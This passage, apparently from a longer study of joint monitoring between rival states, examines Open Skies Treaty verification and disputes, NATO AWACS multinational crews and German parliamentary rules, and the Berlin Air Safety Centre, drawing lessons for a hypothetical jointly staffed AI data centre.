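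Members completed the main digital rules in the spring of 2010. The treaty let its commission update the sensors, and the commission treated digital cameras as a kind of video sensor. It could therefore adopt the rules without asking every parliament to ratify an amendment, though it still needed every member's consent. Certification added further delay. Russia presented the first digital camera system in 2013 but did not fly it on an observation mission until July 2014, after the United States had taken eight months to sign the certificate.

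Spitzer describes the procedure that replaced the one for film. The host's people still ride along and check that the aircraft flies at the certified height. After landing, the two sides seal the storage devices for the journey to the processing station. Technicians there turn the raw data into finished pictures in an agreed format, with experts from both states present. They copy the pictures, check that the copies are accurate, erase the raw data, and check that it is gone.

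Spitzer doesn't say why they erase the raw data. Presumably a state that kept it could process it again with better software and recover details missing from the finished pictures. Both states end up with the same pictures, and neither officially has anything more.

The officials also have to trust the processing software, a problem that didn't arise when they developed film. A program could blur part of a picture or save a hidden second copy, and a person watching the screen would see nothing unusual. Members must therefore document their processing software for all the others, and certification now includes a demonstration and a separate meeting for unanswered questions. Good documentation lets an expert work out what a program should do, but it doesn't prove that the computer in the processing station is running that program. The experts still need some way to compare the documented program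 with the one on the computer.

The new procedure isn't always faster, although its supporters promised it would be. Laboratories could usually develop film overnight, but Spitzer expected the new American system to take several days because its software had to join pictures from several cameras. He considers the pictures highly authentic, and reports that satellite companies, which process their own data with no outsider watching, accept that they can't match that authenticity.

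Erasure is the least certain step. Experts can confirm that a storage device is empty, but not that nobody copied its data to another device before it was sealed. To rule out a copy, they have to rely on the monitors who sat beside the operators during the flight and the inspectors who searched the aircraft for anything that could hold one.

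## What joint flights could not settle

While the Open Skies Treaty was in operation, governments' public disputes were mostly about where aircraft could fly. They hardly ever accused a crew of cheating with a camera. The routine of inspections, monitors and signed mission reports seems to have worked, but it gave members no way to decide whether a state had the right to close part of its airspace.

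### The record

More than 1,500 flights took place under the Open Skies Treaty between its entry into force in January 2002 and 2020 (Davis, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*). Almost a third went over Russia and Belarus (Graef 2020, *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*). A typical year had about a hundred flights in total. In 2017 the United States flew 16 missions over Russia and Belarus, while Russia flew 42 over NATO countries, including seven over the United States (Spitzer 2018, *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*).

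Totals for refused or shortened flights are harder to find, because members kept most of their reports to themselves. The US State Department, which had an incentive to stress the failures, acknowledged that the "vast majority" of missions passed without incident. Published accounts mention only a handful of disputes over particular flights. Russia rejected a flight plan in 2010 and a segment of a flight in 2019. It also made an American crew leave its agreed route in 2014, and a British crew in 2015, according to a State Department report reposted by Vessel of Interest (2016). In the American case, Russia said that an important person was travelling. Several American missions ended early because the aircraft, which dated from the 1960s, broke down.

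### Kaliningrad and the 500-kilometre limit

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed piece of Russia on the Baltic coast, about 170 kilometres by 100, cut off from the rest of the country by Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish mission flew back and forth across it, and Russia complained of chaos at the region's only international airport. On 10 June Russia told the other members that it would limit each mission to 500 kilometres over the region.

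Russia was entitled to set a limit for flights starting from a new Open Skies airfield in Kaliningrad. But it applied the same limit to flights from Kubinka, near Moscow, which had a maximum flight distance of 5,500 kilometres. *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* (Graef, 2020) sets out the legal arguments. Annex E allows a separate limit for a detached territory if it is more than 600 kilometres from the mainland, or if its distance from an Open Skies airfield exceeds 35 per cent of that airfield's maximum flight distance. For Kubinka, 35 per cent is 1,925 kilometres, so Kaliningrad, about 1,100 kilometres from Moscow, is too close to meet the second condition. Members also agreed in 2004 that no state may shorten the distance allowed from an existing airfield or increase the number of flights needed to see its whole territory.

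Russia replied that it had done neither. A crew from Kubinka could still fly essentially the full distance, and one mission could photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of Kaliningrad.

Observers would need unusual luck to reach the upper figure. The region covers 15,125 square kilometres, so a crew flying a 500-kilometre route would have to photograph a strip about 30 kilometres wide, with no overlaps, to cover it all. A 20-kilometre strip, slightly narrower than American panoramic cameras could manage, would cover about two thirds. Spitzer thinks that full coverage would require flying at 10 kilometres under an almost cloudless sky, but that a crew could photograph most of the known military sites in one flight. The limit therefore restricted observers fairly little. But Graef points out that the treaty does not allow a separate limit on the grounds that coverage is good.

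Western crews kept to Russia's 500-kilometre limit under protest. In February 2020 Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team fly 505 kilometres, and an American ambassador called the flight "very cooperative". But according to a later American report, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, Russia had not changed its standing policy.

### The Georgian border and a year without flights

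The treaty forbids crews to fly within ten kilometres of the border of a state that hasn't joined it. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Since neither had joined the treaty, Russia held that the rule applied along its border with them. Every other member regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which had joined, and concluded that the rule did not apply.

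The disagreement had no practical effect until May 2010, when Russia rejected an American and Romanian flight plan that entered the strip beside Abkhazia. Little imagery was lost, since a panoramic camera can photograph across ten kilometres from outside the strip, but Georgia objected to what the refusal implied about its territory. In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would accept no more Russian flights, although Russia had flown over the country once a year from 2004 to 2011, despite the 2008 war. The treaty does not provide for suspending obligations to a single member, so Georgia's response to an alleged breach was probably also a breach.

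This quarrel between two members stopped regular observation flights for all 34 in 2018. Each autumn, members agreed on who would fly over whom the following year. In October 2017 Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia withheld its consent to the entire plan. Under Article III, if members can't agree on a particular state's flights within three weeks, its allocation from the previous year stands. On a plain reading, that rule should have saved most of the flights, but members did not use it that way. Teams kept in practice with training flights until October 2018, when Russia dropped its request.

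In March 2018, Russia offered to reopen the border strip if Georgia accepted Russian flights. The deal would have let both sides fly without settling who owned Abkhazia, but they never agreed on it.

### The aircraft the United States would not sign for

A separate dispute in 2018 concerned equipment. From 2 to 11 September, teams met at Kubinka to examine two new Russian Tupolev 214 aircraft and their digital cameras. Every delegation except the American one signed the certification report, without which Russia could not use the aircraft. On 19 September the United States announced that it was ready to sign.

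The United States gave no public reason for either decision. If its experts had found a technical fault, Russia would have had trouble correcting it and demonstrating the fix in eight days, so the objection was more likely political. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) attributes the delay in the 2018 flights to the American refusal. But the flights had stopped on 1 January, eight months before the examination, so the deadlock over Georgia is a better explanation.

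### A refused segment over an exercise

In September 2019 an American and Canadian team was flying a mission over Russia during Tsentr, a large military exercise that Russia holds every four years. Russia had agreed to let the team fly a second segment over the exercise, but on 20 September it refused, citing flight safety.

Russia's best argument is that the treaty let it respond to a danger in the air by proposing another time. It says it offered another slot, which the Americans turned down. However, Russia had already agreed to this plan, and its deadline for proposing changes had passed. If the new slot fell after the manoeuvres, the team would also have photographed an empty training ground.

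### Restrictions in return

By then the United States had restrictions of its own. In September 2017 it told the other members that from January it would limit Russian flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, to 900 kilometres and stop Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases, Robins and Ellsworth. It described these as lawful measures to encourage Russia to return to compliance. Russia responded by closing three of its airfields to American missions.

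A list of Russian complaints published by the European Leadership Network (2020) gives the legal case against the American measures. The United States had measured the Hawaiian limit from a refuelling airfield, whereas the treaty sets distances only from Open Skies airfields. Russia said a correct calculation would have given at least 1,160 kilometres, and that a crew couldn't safely fly the full distance it was entitled to without a night's rest.

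Hawaii lies far more than 600 kilometres from the American mainland, so it passes the test in Annex E that Kaliningrad fails. The United States therefore had a better claim to set some limit there, though perhaps not the one it chose. But it had announced the limit as a response to Russia's conduct, which made it look like a penalty, and the two governments were now punishing each other by reducing the openness both had agreed to.

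### A commission that could not rule

Members took these disputes to the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, where every member has a seat. Under Article X, the commission considers questions of compliance and tries to resolve differences of interpretation. But the accused state can block a finding by withholding its consent, and the treaty's articles name no court or arbitrator to hear the dispute after that. By contrast, the nuclear inspection agency's Board could find Iran in non-compliance over Iran's objections.

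The commission did settle disputes when the accused state was willing to give way. In 2016 Russia lifted its height restrictions over Chechnya, and the United States opened its remaining island territories. In 2017 Russia promised to stop closing airspace for important travellers. Members reached these useful results without a ruling.

A state could also block the commission over something unrelated to flying. From January 2011 Greece insisted that the agenda include Cyprus's application to join. Turkey, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, refused, and the commission took no decisions for at least eighteen months.

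Article XII covers compensation for damage, and a 1994 US statement recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database addresses who should pay if an aircraft supplied by the host injures someone or damages property. Neither text provides compensation for photographs that a crew was unable to take. When a host prohibits a whole flight, the flight doesn't count against the visitors' quota, so they can come back. A later flight can make up for a lost view of a naval base, but not for a lost view of an exercise that has since ended.

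### The American withdrawal and the intelligence complaint

On 21 May 2020 Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It gave formal notice the next day and left on 22 November, after the six months the treaty requires. Pompeo cited Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and its refusal of a flight segment. He said that Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Twelve European foreign ministries said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and would stay in the treaty.

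Pompeo also charged that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to plan missile strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. American officers had worried about this since 2016, when Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that digital techniques would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on bases and ports. According to the Congressional Research Service, another commander feared that better cameras would let Russia make up for its satellites' weaknesses.

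Defenders of the treaty replied that the 30-centimetre limit applied to digital cameras as well as film, and that the Americans received copies of the images and could see exactly what Russia had photographed. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, note that the administration also dismissed the flights as outdated because anyone could download commercial satellite images. If that was true, it is hard to see what Russia was gaining from the flights. A former head of the US Navy's strategic missile programme had told Congress that they added only incrementally to what Russia learned by other means.

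The reply is strong, but it doesn't show that Russia gained nothing. A former American official told Reif and Bugos that the United States had used the flights to photograph Russian railways that were hard to capture in a single satellite pass. The pictures helped it understand how Russia might move nuclear warheads. Russian analysts could presumably do something similar with American infrastructure. The host can also see from its copy of the film what the visitors photographed, but not how they plan to use the pictures. Even so, gathering military information was the purpose of the treaty, and the United States flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over it. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, conceded that the Russian practice was "not a violation per se".

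### Russia's demand about shared pictures

After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia feared that NATO members would keep giving it pictures of Russian territory, which the treaty makes available only to members. In *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*, Graef suggested that the remaining Western members could publicly promise not to share the pictures, but admitted that nobody could verify the promise. He thought Russia cared more about its standing relative to the United States than about secrecy, since American satellites could already take pictures that were as good or better.

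On 22 December 2020 Russia asked the other members to accept new data rules in a legally binding form before 1 January, or it would begin to withdraw. It also wanted assurances that they would not close areas with American bases to its flights. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking. The ten-day deadline over the Christmas holidays suggests that Russia didn't expect agreement. Its worry was still reasonable, because a state that leaves a sharing arrangement can get the data from an ally that stays.

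Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it was starting the domestic procedure for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. In May the new American administration said it would not rejoin, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June and left on 18 December.

The treaty still has 32 members, though they no longer include both of the rivals whose relations its commission was meant to manage. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* describes monthly meetings in Vienna and a yearly review of who may fly over whom. But 28 of the 32 members now belong to NATO, whose members had agreed not to fly over one another. If they still observe that agreement, they can fly only over Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and unarmed aircraft can't enter a war zone.

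### Did the flights fail, or the governments?

There is a good case that the crews did their work and governments ended the arrangement for other reasons. Flights continued after Russia seized Crimea, including about twenty by Western states over the Russian side of the Ukrainian border between April and July 2014, when they badly wanted to know what was there. By 2020 the Kaliningrad limit was almost six years old and the Georgian dispute ten, so neither explains why the United States left that year. Politics explains the date better. In its public reports from 2005 to 2017, the State Department criticised Russia without formally finding it in violation. In the 2018 report, the first prepared entirely by the Trump administration, it made that finding about restrictions already years old. By 2020 the administration had also left the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.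 The Carnegie Endowment (2021) likewise presents Open Skies as a casualty of the wider conflict between Russia and the West.

A system that records breaches but can't rule on them weakens over time. Each government could repeat its legal case for years without any risk of losing it, and could put pressure on the other only by restricting its flights. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, the United States responded with a limit over Hawaii, and Russia then closed airfields. When American opponents of the treaty wanted grounds for leaving, they could cite real, unresolved complaints.

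A tribunal would have helped with only some of these disputes. Judges could have decided the Kaliningrad dispute from the wording of an annex and the 2004 decision. They could hardly have settled the dispute between Russia and Georgia over who owns Abkhazia, and a ruling on the Tsentr flight would have come after the exercise ended. A government that lost a case could still have withdrawn with six months' notice. The arrangement probably ended when it did because of the wider quarrel, and the lack of rulings made it easier to abandon.

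The flights therefore achieved about half of joint accountability, because everyone knew which government had refused what, but nobody could make that government answer for it. Both states signed the mission plan, and Russia defended its refusal in September 2019 without denying it. Punishing anyone aboard would not have helped. The monitors and camera operators had followed their instructions, and the officials who closed the airspace were on the ground, where the rules about flight personnel did not apply to them.

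## One crew under one command: NATO's AWACS aircraft

Open Skies flights put people from two states in one aircraft, but each group had its own job and took its own government's orders. NATO mixes nationalities more thoroughly in its AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) aircraft. A Dutch officer can run the mission while Germans, Americans and Italians work at the consoles. The crew members come from allied states, and none of them is there to monitor another. But a government has called its people home from these crews just as an operation began, and a jointly run data centre would face the same risk.

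### What the crew can see and do

The aircraft is a converted Boeing 707 with a radar in a nine-metre dome on its back. According to NATO's *AWACS*, updated in July 2026, the radar covers an area about the size of Poland from 30,000 feet and detects low-flying aircraft 400 kilometres away. Hills and the curve of the earth prevent a ground radar from detecting low-flying aircraft at that distance. Three of the aircraft, flying in overlapping circuits, can cover all of central Europe.

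NATO's AWACS aircraft are unarmed, but their crews direct aircraft that carry weapons. During the 2011 air campaign over Libya, the crews gave orders to every NATO aircraft involved, including fighters, tankers and drones, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011). Visser's *2011 NATO E-3s during Operation Unified Protector* (2018), an aviation writer's report from the unit's base, describes some of the work. Before bombers went in, the AWACS crew made sure that any drones in the area were flying above the bombers. The crew preferred to exchange the coordinates of ground targets as text, because a long string of digits is easy to mishear on the radio. Surveillance controllers deleted duplicate reports of the same aircraft from the radar picture.

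A dishonest person could misuse any of these tasks. A controller could delete a real aircraft's track along with the duplicates, or change one digit in a target's position. Even a crew member who changes no data can see where the friendly aircraft are.

### A unit that NATO owns

NATO itself owns its AWACS fleet, whereas most of the forces that serve under its flag belong to member states. The alliance decided in December 1978 to buy 18 of the aircraft. The participating countries have since spent or committed about $13 billion, which NATO calls too much for any single country. They fly together because they share the cost, and nobody designed the crews to let one government check on another.

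The unit, formally the NATO E-3A Component, is based at Geilenkirchen in western Germany, near the Dutch border. It reported about 2,900 military and civilian staff in a brochure (NATO E-3A Component, 2011). Sixteen nations supplied its military personnel at the time, and 19 supply its crews now.

The 2012 edition of NATO's *AWACS* lists a standard crew of 16. Today three people fly the aircraft and about 12 carry out the mission, though the unit can change the mission crew to suit the task. Some of the mission crew build the air picture and some direct fighters. Others manage the data links that send the picture to users elsewhere, or look after the radar, computers and radios.

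People from so many air forces can fill these posts because NATO sets common standards for them. *Capable, Ready and Relevant* (Mueller 2013), an American general's account of the unit he then commanded, lists ten kinds of surveillance task and 19 kinds of battle management that crews must be ready to perform. Crews work in English, the usual language of NATO air operations. Everyone in the unit, including civilians, must also stay current each year in basic skills for working from a poorly equipped airfield. Mueller thought crews learned most from large live exercises, but these were rare, so he wanted a network of simulators in as many member countries as possible.

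In the air, an officer called the tactical director is responsible for the mission overall, while the pilots remain responsible for flying safely. Senior commanders can delegate some of their authority to the director, so that the crew can act on what it sees without first asking a headquarters on the ground. Kees Pauw, a Dutch lieutenant colonel, was one of the tactical directors over Libya. He also commanded the unit's detachment at Trapani in Sicily, where his superiors put him in charge of about 80 British staff who had brought two radar aircraft. The unit's chain of command leads up to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American.

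The crew serve under one commander, but most are on loan from their own armed forces. Under NATO's 1951 agreement on troops stationed in one another's countries, each state keeps the power to discipline its own people abroad and has the first right to try them for offences committed on duty. A Dutch tactical director can report a Norwegian who ignored his orders, and can presumably keep him off the next flight, but Norway decides whether to punish him.

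### Does any rule mix the nationalities?

NATO's public descriptions of the crew define the posts by skill and don't reserve any for a particular nationality. The mix seems to depend on which countries happen to fill which posts. Britain contributes its own radar aircraft to the same force, with all-Royal Air Force crews, so NATO evidently accepts an air picture produced by a single nationality. In 2011 the unit also flew over Libya after Germany withdrew its soldiers, who usually filled about a third of the seats. NATO could still have a narrower restriction, such as reserving certain code equipment for certain nationals, and would have little reason to publish it.

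In spring 2003 the unit flew 105 missions over Turkey, and Germans took part in every one. This would probably have happened by chance, even without a rule requiring it. If a third of the qualified people are German and the roster ignores nationality, only about one 16-person crew in 650 will include no Germans.

The same roster would be much less reliable at putting two different nationalities side by side. Two neighbouring seats would both go to Germans on one flight in nine, and sometimes to two people of another shared nationality. To guarantee an American and a Chinese engineer at every transfer, a charter must therefore require it explicitly, however varied the centre's workforce is.

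### Why Germany has to ask its parliament

A government that lends people to a multinational force often sets limits, called national caveats, on what they may do there. Germany's caveats carry unusual legal weight because its highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, has ruled on AWACS crews several times.

The first ruling came in April 1993. The UN Security Council had banned flights over Bosnia, and NATO was about to enforce the ban with fighters guided by AWACS crews. Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Germans made up a third of those crews and that it was unclear whether the constitution let them join a combat mission outside NATO's traditional area. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government wanted them to fly. The opposition Social Democrats and Kohl's coalition partners, the Free Democrats, both challenged the decision in court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Historic--and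 Right--Step by Germany*, a divided court let the Germans take part.

In its full judgment of 12 July 1994, the court held that the constitution permitted deployments outside NATO territory, but that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to approve them first (German History in Documents and Images, *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*). A simple majority is enough, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). In an emergency the government may send troops at once, but it must then seek the Bundestag's approval without delay and bring them home if the Bundestag demands it. The Bundestag can't send troops on its own initiative.

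This left open how close to fighting a deployment had to come before it needed a Bundestag vote. The question arose in 2003, when Turkey feared an Iraqi attack in response to the coming American invasion. NATO sent two AWACS aircraft to Turkey and later added two more. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and purely defensive, and saw no need for a vote. On the day the war began, the Free Democrats, by now in opposition, asked the Bundestag to demand one, but it refused by 303 votes to 274. They then asked the court to stop German soldiers from flying until the Bundestag had approved.

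The Federal Constitutional Court (2003) refused to intervene before it had decided who was right. It compared the harm of a mistake in either direction. If it wrongly let the flights go on, the Bundestag would lose its say over an armed operation. If it wrongly intervened, the government would have to win a vote during a crisis or pull its soldiers out, which would weaken the AWACS unit and damage Germany's reputation as a reliable ally. The court didn't think the first harm was clearly greater, and it sets a high bar for interfering in foreign policy at short notice.

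Five years later, in its final judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. The Bundestag must vote when concrete evidence suggests that a deployment may lead to the use of force and German soldiers can expect to be drawn in soon. A mere possibility of fighting isn't enough, since armed forces can run into fighting almost anywhere. In 2003 Iraq had threatened every American ally in the region, and NATO had sent Patriot missiles to Turkey as well as the aircraft. From 20 March, new rules also let NATO forces attack any aircraft with recognisably hostile intent. After that, whether the German crew members were drawn into combat depended only on whether Iraq decided to attack.

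The court's treatment of unarmed people matters most for mixed crews. It held that soldiers who pass on information needed for firing a weapon are involved in an armed operation, even if they carry no weapon. It also declined to assess each crew member's job separately, because the aircraft, the ground stations and the missiles worked as one system. On that reasoning, a German technician who only keeps the radar running needs the Bundestag's approval as much as a German who directs fighters, so NATO can't avoid the requirement by giving Germans only support jobs.

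The vote also has to come before the flights. The judges cited General Johann-Georg Dora, a German who had commanded the AWACS unit from 2000 to 2003. He testified that withdrawing the Germans had been impossible in practice because they made up too much of the crews, Germany and the United States took turns commanding the unit, and NATO would have had to end the whole operation. If that was true, a vote after the flights began could not have changed anything.

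### The withdrawal of 2011

In March 2011 the Security Council authorised a no-fly zone over Libya, and Germany abstained. When NATO began enforcing an arms embargo off the Libyan coast, Germany took two frigates and two other ships back under its own command. A defence ministry spokesman confirmed in SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011) that Germany had also withdrawn 60 to 70 soldiers from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean, which Dora had called impossible. If the soldiers had stayed aboard while their crewmates directed air strikes, the 2008 judgment would almost certainly have required a vote.

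At the same time, Germany offered 300 soldiers for AWACS flights over Afghanistan. The unit had started flying there in January, but Germany had put off deciding whether to take part, according to Bruxelles2's *The Bundeswehr is fine, it's coming*. On 25 March the Bundestag approved the offer by 407 votes to 113, with 32 abstentions. Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011) reported that the aim was to free other NATO crews for Libya. The crew members whom the Germans replaced over Afghanistan could go to Sicily.

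The gap in Sicily was not very large. Visser describes two full crews and a reserve crew at Trapani, or 48 people at 16 per crew. About 16 of them would have been German on the usual share. By his count the unit flew 247 missions and 2,120 hours in the Libya operation, which is just over one flight a day, each lasting eight or nine hours. The unit's own figures, in NATO E-3A Component's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector* (2014), are nearly the same.

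American and British radar aircraft also helped the unit, flying mostly by day while NATO's own aircraft flew most of the evenings and nights. French aircraft took part too, and a Greek one helped cover the east of the country. In the first week each air force flew its own missions with little coordination, and then they divided the day into eight-hour slots. Handovers to or from the French took longer because their aircraft lacked some of the control systems on NATO's. The French also had no access to the text chat that NATO and British crews used. A replacement crew member from the same unit would not have had these problems, having trained on the same consoles.

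Neither account mentions the unit cancelling any flights for lack of Germans. But Visser doesn't discuss the withdrawal, and the unit's figures come from a ceremony at which its commander called the missions a great success. One Dutch tactical director told Visser that his crew were often too busy to fetch their own coffee, which he had never experienced before, but the pace of the air campaign could explain that without any shortage of people. The Afghan flights didn't suffer in any obvious way either. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they continued until 2014, reached a total of 1,250, and ended with a German colonel in charge of the detachment.

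The clearest damage was to Germany's standing. An American foreign policy researcher complained to Stars and Stripes that Germany's absence as a clear alliance partner was becoming a habit.

Events in 2011 cast some doubt on Dora's testimony. Schröder's government had made a similar claim in 2003, but it was trying to persuade the court to let the crews stay, so it had an interest in making a withdrawal sound disastrous. DW's *German Court Allows Crews to Stay in Surveillance Planes* put the number of Germans flying over Turkey at about 20, not many more than the about 16 seats that needed filling in Sicily.

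But Dora may have been right about 2003. The unit flew about two missions a day over Turkey, nearly twice the later rate, and from 18 March it kept watch around the clock. American radar aircraft were busy with the war in Iraq, and there was no second operation in which German soldiers could relieve their colleagues. The unit could do without its German crew members in 2011 because other air forces shared the work and the Germans remained available elsewhere.

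### Greeks and Turks in the same unit

Greece and Turkey come closest to being rivals within the AWACS force. Both joined NATO in 1952 and have since nearly gone to war more than once, over Cyprus and over islands and airspace in the Aegean. Both are full members of the AWACS programme, and the unit has forward bases at Aktion in Greece and Konya in Turkey.

Their people evidently also serve in the crews. In 2012 the programme had 17 full members, and 16 nations supplied crews. The exception was presumably Luxembourg, which has no air force.

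A Greek and a Turkish operator on the same flight could each learn something useful to their own government, such as how quickly the other country's fighters respond to an intruder. A radar picture of the Aegean shows both countries' fighters, and each country regularly accuses the other's pilots of flying where they shouldn't. NATO could avoid the problem by keeping its flights away from the disputed airspace or by putting the two on different crews, and neither would require a published rule.

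Mueller praises the men and women of 16 nations who work "side-by-side" in the unit, but a serving commander is unlikely to report a quarrel between two of them in a military journal. Both countries have stayed in the programme, which is firmer evidence and suggests that both governments find the aircraft useful against threats from elsewhere. It is less informative about paired staffing, because neither government depends on its own crew members to stop the other from cheating.

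Greeks and Turks might not serve together on NATO's next radar aircraft. NATO still has 14 of its original 18 AWACS aircraft, and the members are paying about $1 billion to keep them useful until 2035. Eleven allies announced in 2026 that they would jointly buy up to ten GlobalEye radar aircraft from the Swedish company Saab to replace part of the fleet. Germany is one of the buyers, but Greece, Turkey and the United States are not. NATO also plans to connect the new aircraft to radars and other sensors on the ground, at sea and in space, many of which will belong to individual members.

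### What allies can take for granted

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO sent seven AWACS aircraft to the United States. Over seven months, 830 crew members from 13 countries patrolled US airspace, according to NATO. The United States could let them watch its airspace because they had the same enemy, answered to the same command, and held security clearances that NATO members accept from one another. The crews could also have learned little from the air picture that their governments couldn't have asked for.

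Rival states could not count on any of this. If Russia had been one of the 13 countries, the surveillance picture itself would have been the most sensitive thing aboard, and shared training would not have made it safe to show to Russian crew members. AWACS crews are valuable because they act quickly on what they see. NATO's accounts of the crew don't describe a second officer who must approve the tactical director's orders on behalf of another government, and adding one would slow every decision.

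Shared training would still be useful between rivals, but in a more limited form. AWACS operators who can take over each other's consoles make the crew more resilient, but an engineer from a rival state who could fill every post in a data centre would have more opportunities to copy or alter something. A charter could borrow NATO's practice of setting one standard for each post, so that American and Chinese engineers had to pass the same test before handling a transfer. It could then limit each engineer to the posts they had a reason to fill.

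Reserve crews would be less useful for paired AI staff. At Trapani, one reserve crew backed up two working crews, and any qualified ally could replace a missing German. At a paired post, a Chinese engineer's replacement must also be Chinese, or the pairing loses its purpose. Reserves would therefore cover illness or a resignation, but would not help if Beijing recalled all its engineers at once.

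Knowing each government's caveats in advance would help rivals at least as much as it helps allies. In March 2011 Germany decided where its extra soldiers would serve, how many could go and that their mission would end in January 2012. Approval was also quick. The cabinet was due to decide on a Wednesday, and the Bundestag voted that Friday. In 2003 Schröder's government said several times that it would take its soldiers off the aircraft if Turkey entered the war. NATO's commanders therefore knew when they would lose a third of their crews, though Dora doubted that they could have carried on without the German soldiers.

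## Rival officers who shared a control room or inspected each other

NATO's AWACS crews could share one radar picture because their governments had the same enemies. Officers from opposing sides have also worked in one room, for almost 45 years in Berlin and for less than a month in Colorado. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992. The United States and Russia also agreed in 2000 to set up a permanent warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened, for reasons that had little to do with spying.

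### How a flight crossed the desks in Berlin

The Berlin Air Safety Centre opened in February 1946, two months after the four powers agreed on it. Crromwellman (2020), a contributor to a pilots' forum, recalls that the three air corridors were each 20 miles wide and that the control zone around the city was a circle 40 miles across, centred on the building where the officers sat. According to *Berlin Air Safety Center*, an entry in Fandom's online encyclopaedia, each power supplied a chief controller, a deputy and a duty controller, all from its air force. The Soviet Union kept a controller and an interpreter on duty.

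When a British airliner was due to fly from Hanover to Berlin, its operator sent the flight plan to the British desk. The British controller told his Soviet colleague the flight's time, route and height so that the Soviets could keep their own aircraft clear. The Soviet controller stamped the plan with one of three answers, which OPSGROUP's *Berlin's Air Corridors Still Alive* lists as safety guaranteed, permitted without a guarantee, or denied. Controllers at a separate American-run centre guided the airliner once it was in the air.

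This division of labour limited the effect of a Soviet refusal. The Soviet officer dealt only with the plan, and the people talking to the pilot worked for the Americans. The Western powers also regarded the notice as a safety measure, not a request for permission, so a refusal did not ground the aircraft. The Soviets could have stopped it only by force, which they had used in 1952, when MiG fighters attacked an Air France aircraft.

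The Soviets could make a flight more frightening, without forbidding it, by refusing to guarantee its safety. In a case from a British file described by History Commons, they alleged that a cargo aircraft on a routine flight from Berlin to Hamburg had dropped propaganda leaflets on an East German village. They threatened not to guarantee its safety in the corridor until someone had investigated. The pilot denied dropping anything. British officials thought the aircraft had happened to pass a balloon carrying leaflets, though they accepted that a faulty autopilot might have taken it off the centre line. Nobody in the room could settle which account was right, and the next crew still had to decide whether to fly without a guarantee.

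### The blockade and later crises

In June 1948 the Soviets closed the roads, railways and canals into western Berlin but left open the air corridors, which, unlike the land routes, were covered by a written four-power agreement. Seven weeks earlier, the Western officers had rejected a Soviet ban on night flying. That became important once the airlift began, because the aircraft flew around the clock. On the busiest day, in April 1949, nearly 1,400 flights carried supplies into the city, or about one a minute. The Soviet officer could protest about this traffic but could not reduce it.

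On the evening of 7 February 1962, the Soviet controller announced one of his government's claims to reserved airspace, this one in the southern corridor. In *Message From the Supreme Allied Commander, Europe (Norstad)*, Norstad told Washington that airlines flew their normal schedule there the next day, with 20 flights into Berlin and 19 out. American military transports made another 17 flights, and nobody interfered with any of them.

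The Soviets then claimed the airspace up to 7,500 feet in the other two corridors for about two and a half hours one morning. The Royal Air Force planned to fly at exactly those heights, according to *Berlin Air Route Claim Rejected* (Papers Past). N.Z.P.A.-Reuter reported that General Lucius Clay, President Kennedy's representative in Berlin, had already taken the city's mayor, Willy Brandt, through the Hamburg corridor during hours the Soviets wanted for themselves. Edward Heath, then a British minister, told Parliament that the Soviet activities could easily lead to incidents (Hansard, 1962).

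The controllers could pass on the Soviet claim and the Western refusal, but their governments decided whether to test the claim and took their protests to Moscow. The dispute over who could restrict the corridors lasted decades. In April 1965 American and Soviet controllers were exchanging messages about cancelling restrictions on flight levels, according to the U.S. State Department's *Department of State Incoming Telegram Air Corridor Restrictions* (1965). Twenty years later the Soviets still claimed a right to change the corridor rules on their own, according to an assessment the CIA (2010) later released.

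The air safety centre also kept working when there was trouble on the ground. *Air Corridor Pawns* (2019) describes a period before the four powers' 1971 agreement on Berlin when motorists waited in long queues on the autobahn and East German guards took West Berlin's mayor off a train. Airliners still flew in and out as usual.

By staying in the Berlin Air Safety Centre, the Soviets tacitly recognised the West's right to fly the corridors, as Time pointed out. But if they had left, they would have lost advance notice of Western flights and presumably part of their claim to a say over the whole city. The task was also narrow enough to continue despite the dispute, because the officers could agree on where an aircraft would be at ten o'clock without agreeing on who owned Berlin. The only other four-power body that kept working after the Cold War began was Spandau Prison, which had a similarly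 limited job and closed after its last inmate, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987.

### Watching for missiles at New Year 2000

The officers in Berlin exchanged plans that each side meant the other to see, while Russians in Colorado saw information from one of the United States' most secret systems.

In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket launched from Norway for an American nuclear missile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. He and President Clinton agreed in September 1998 to share warnings of missile launches, but Russia broke off the talks the following spring, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia.

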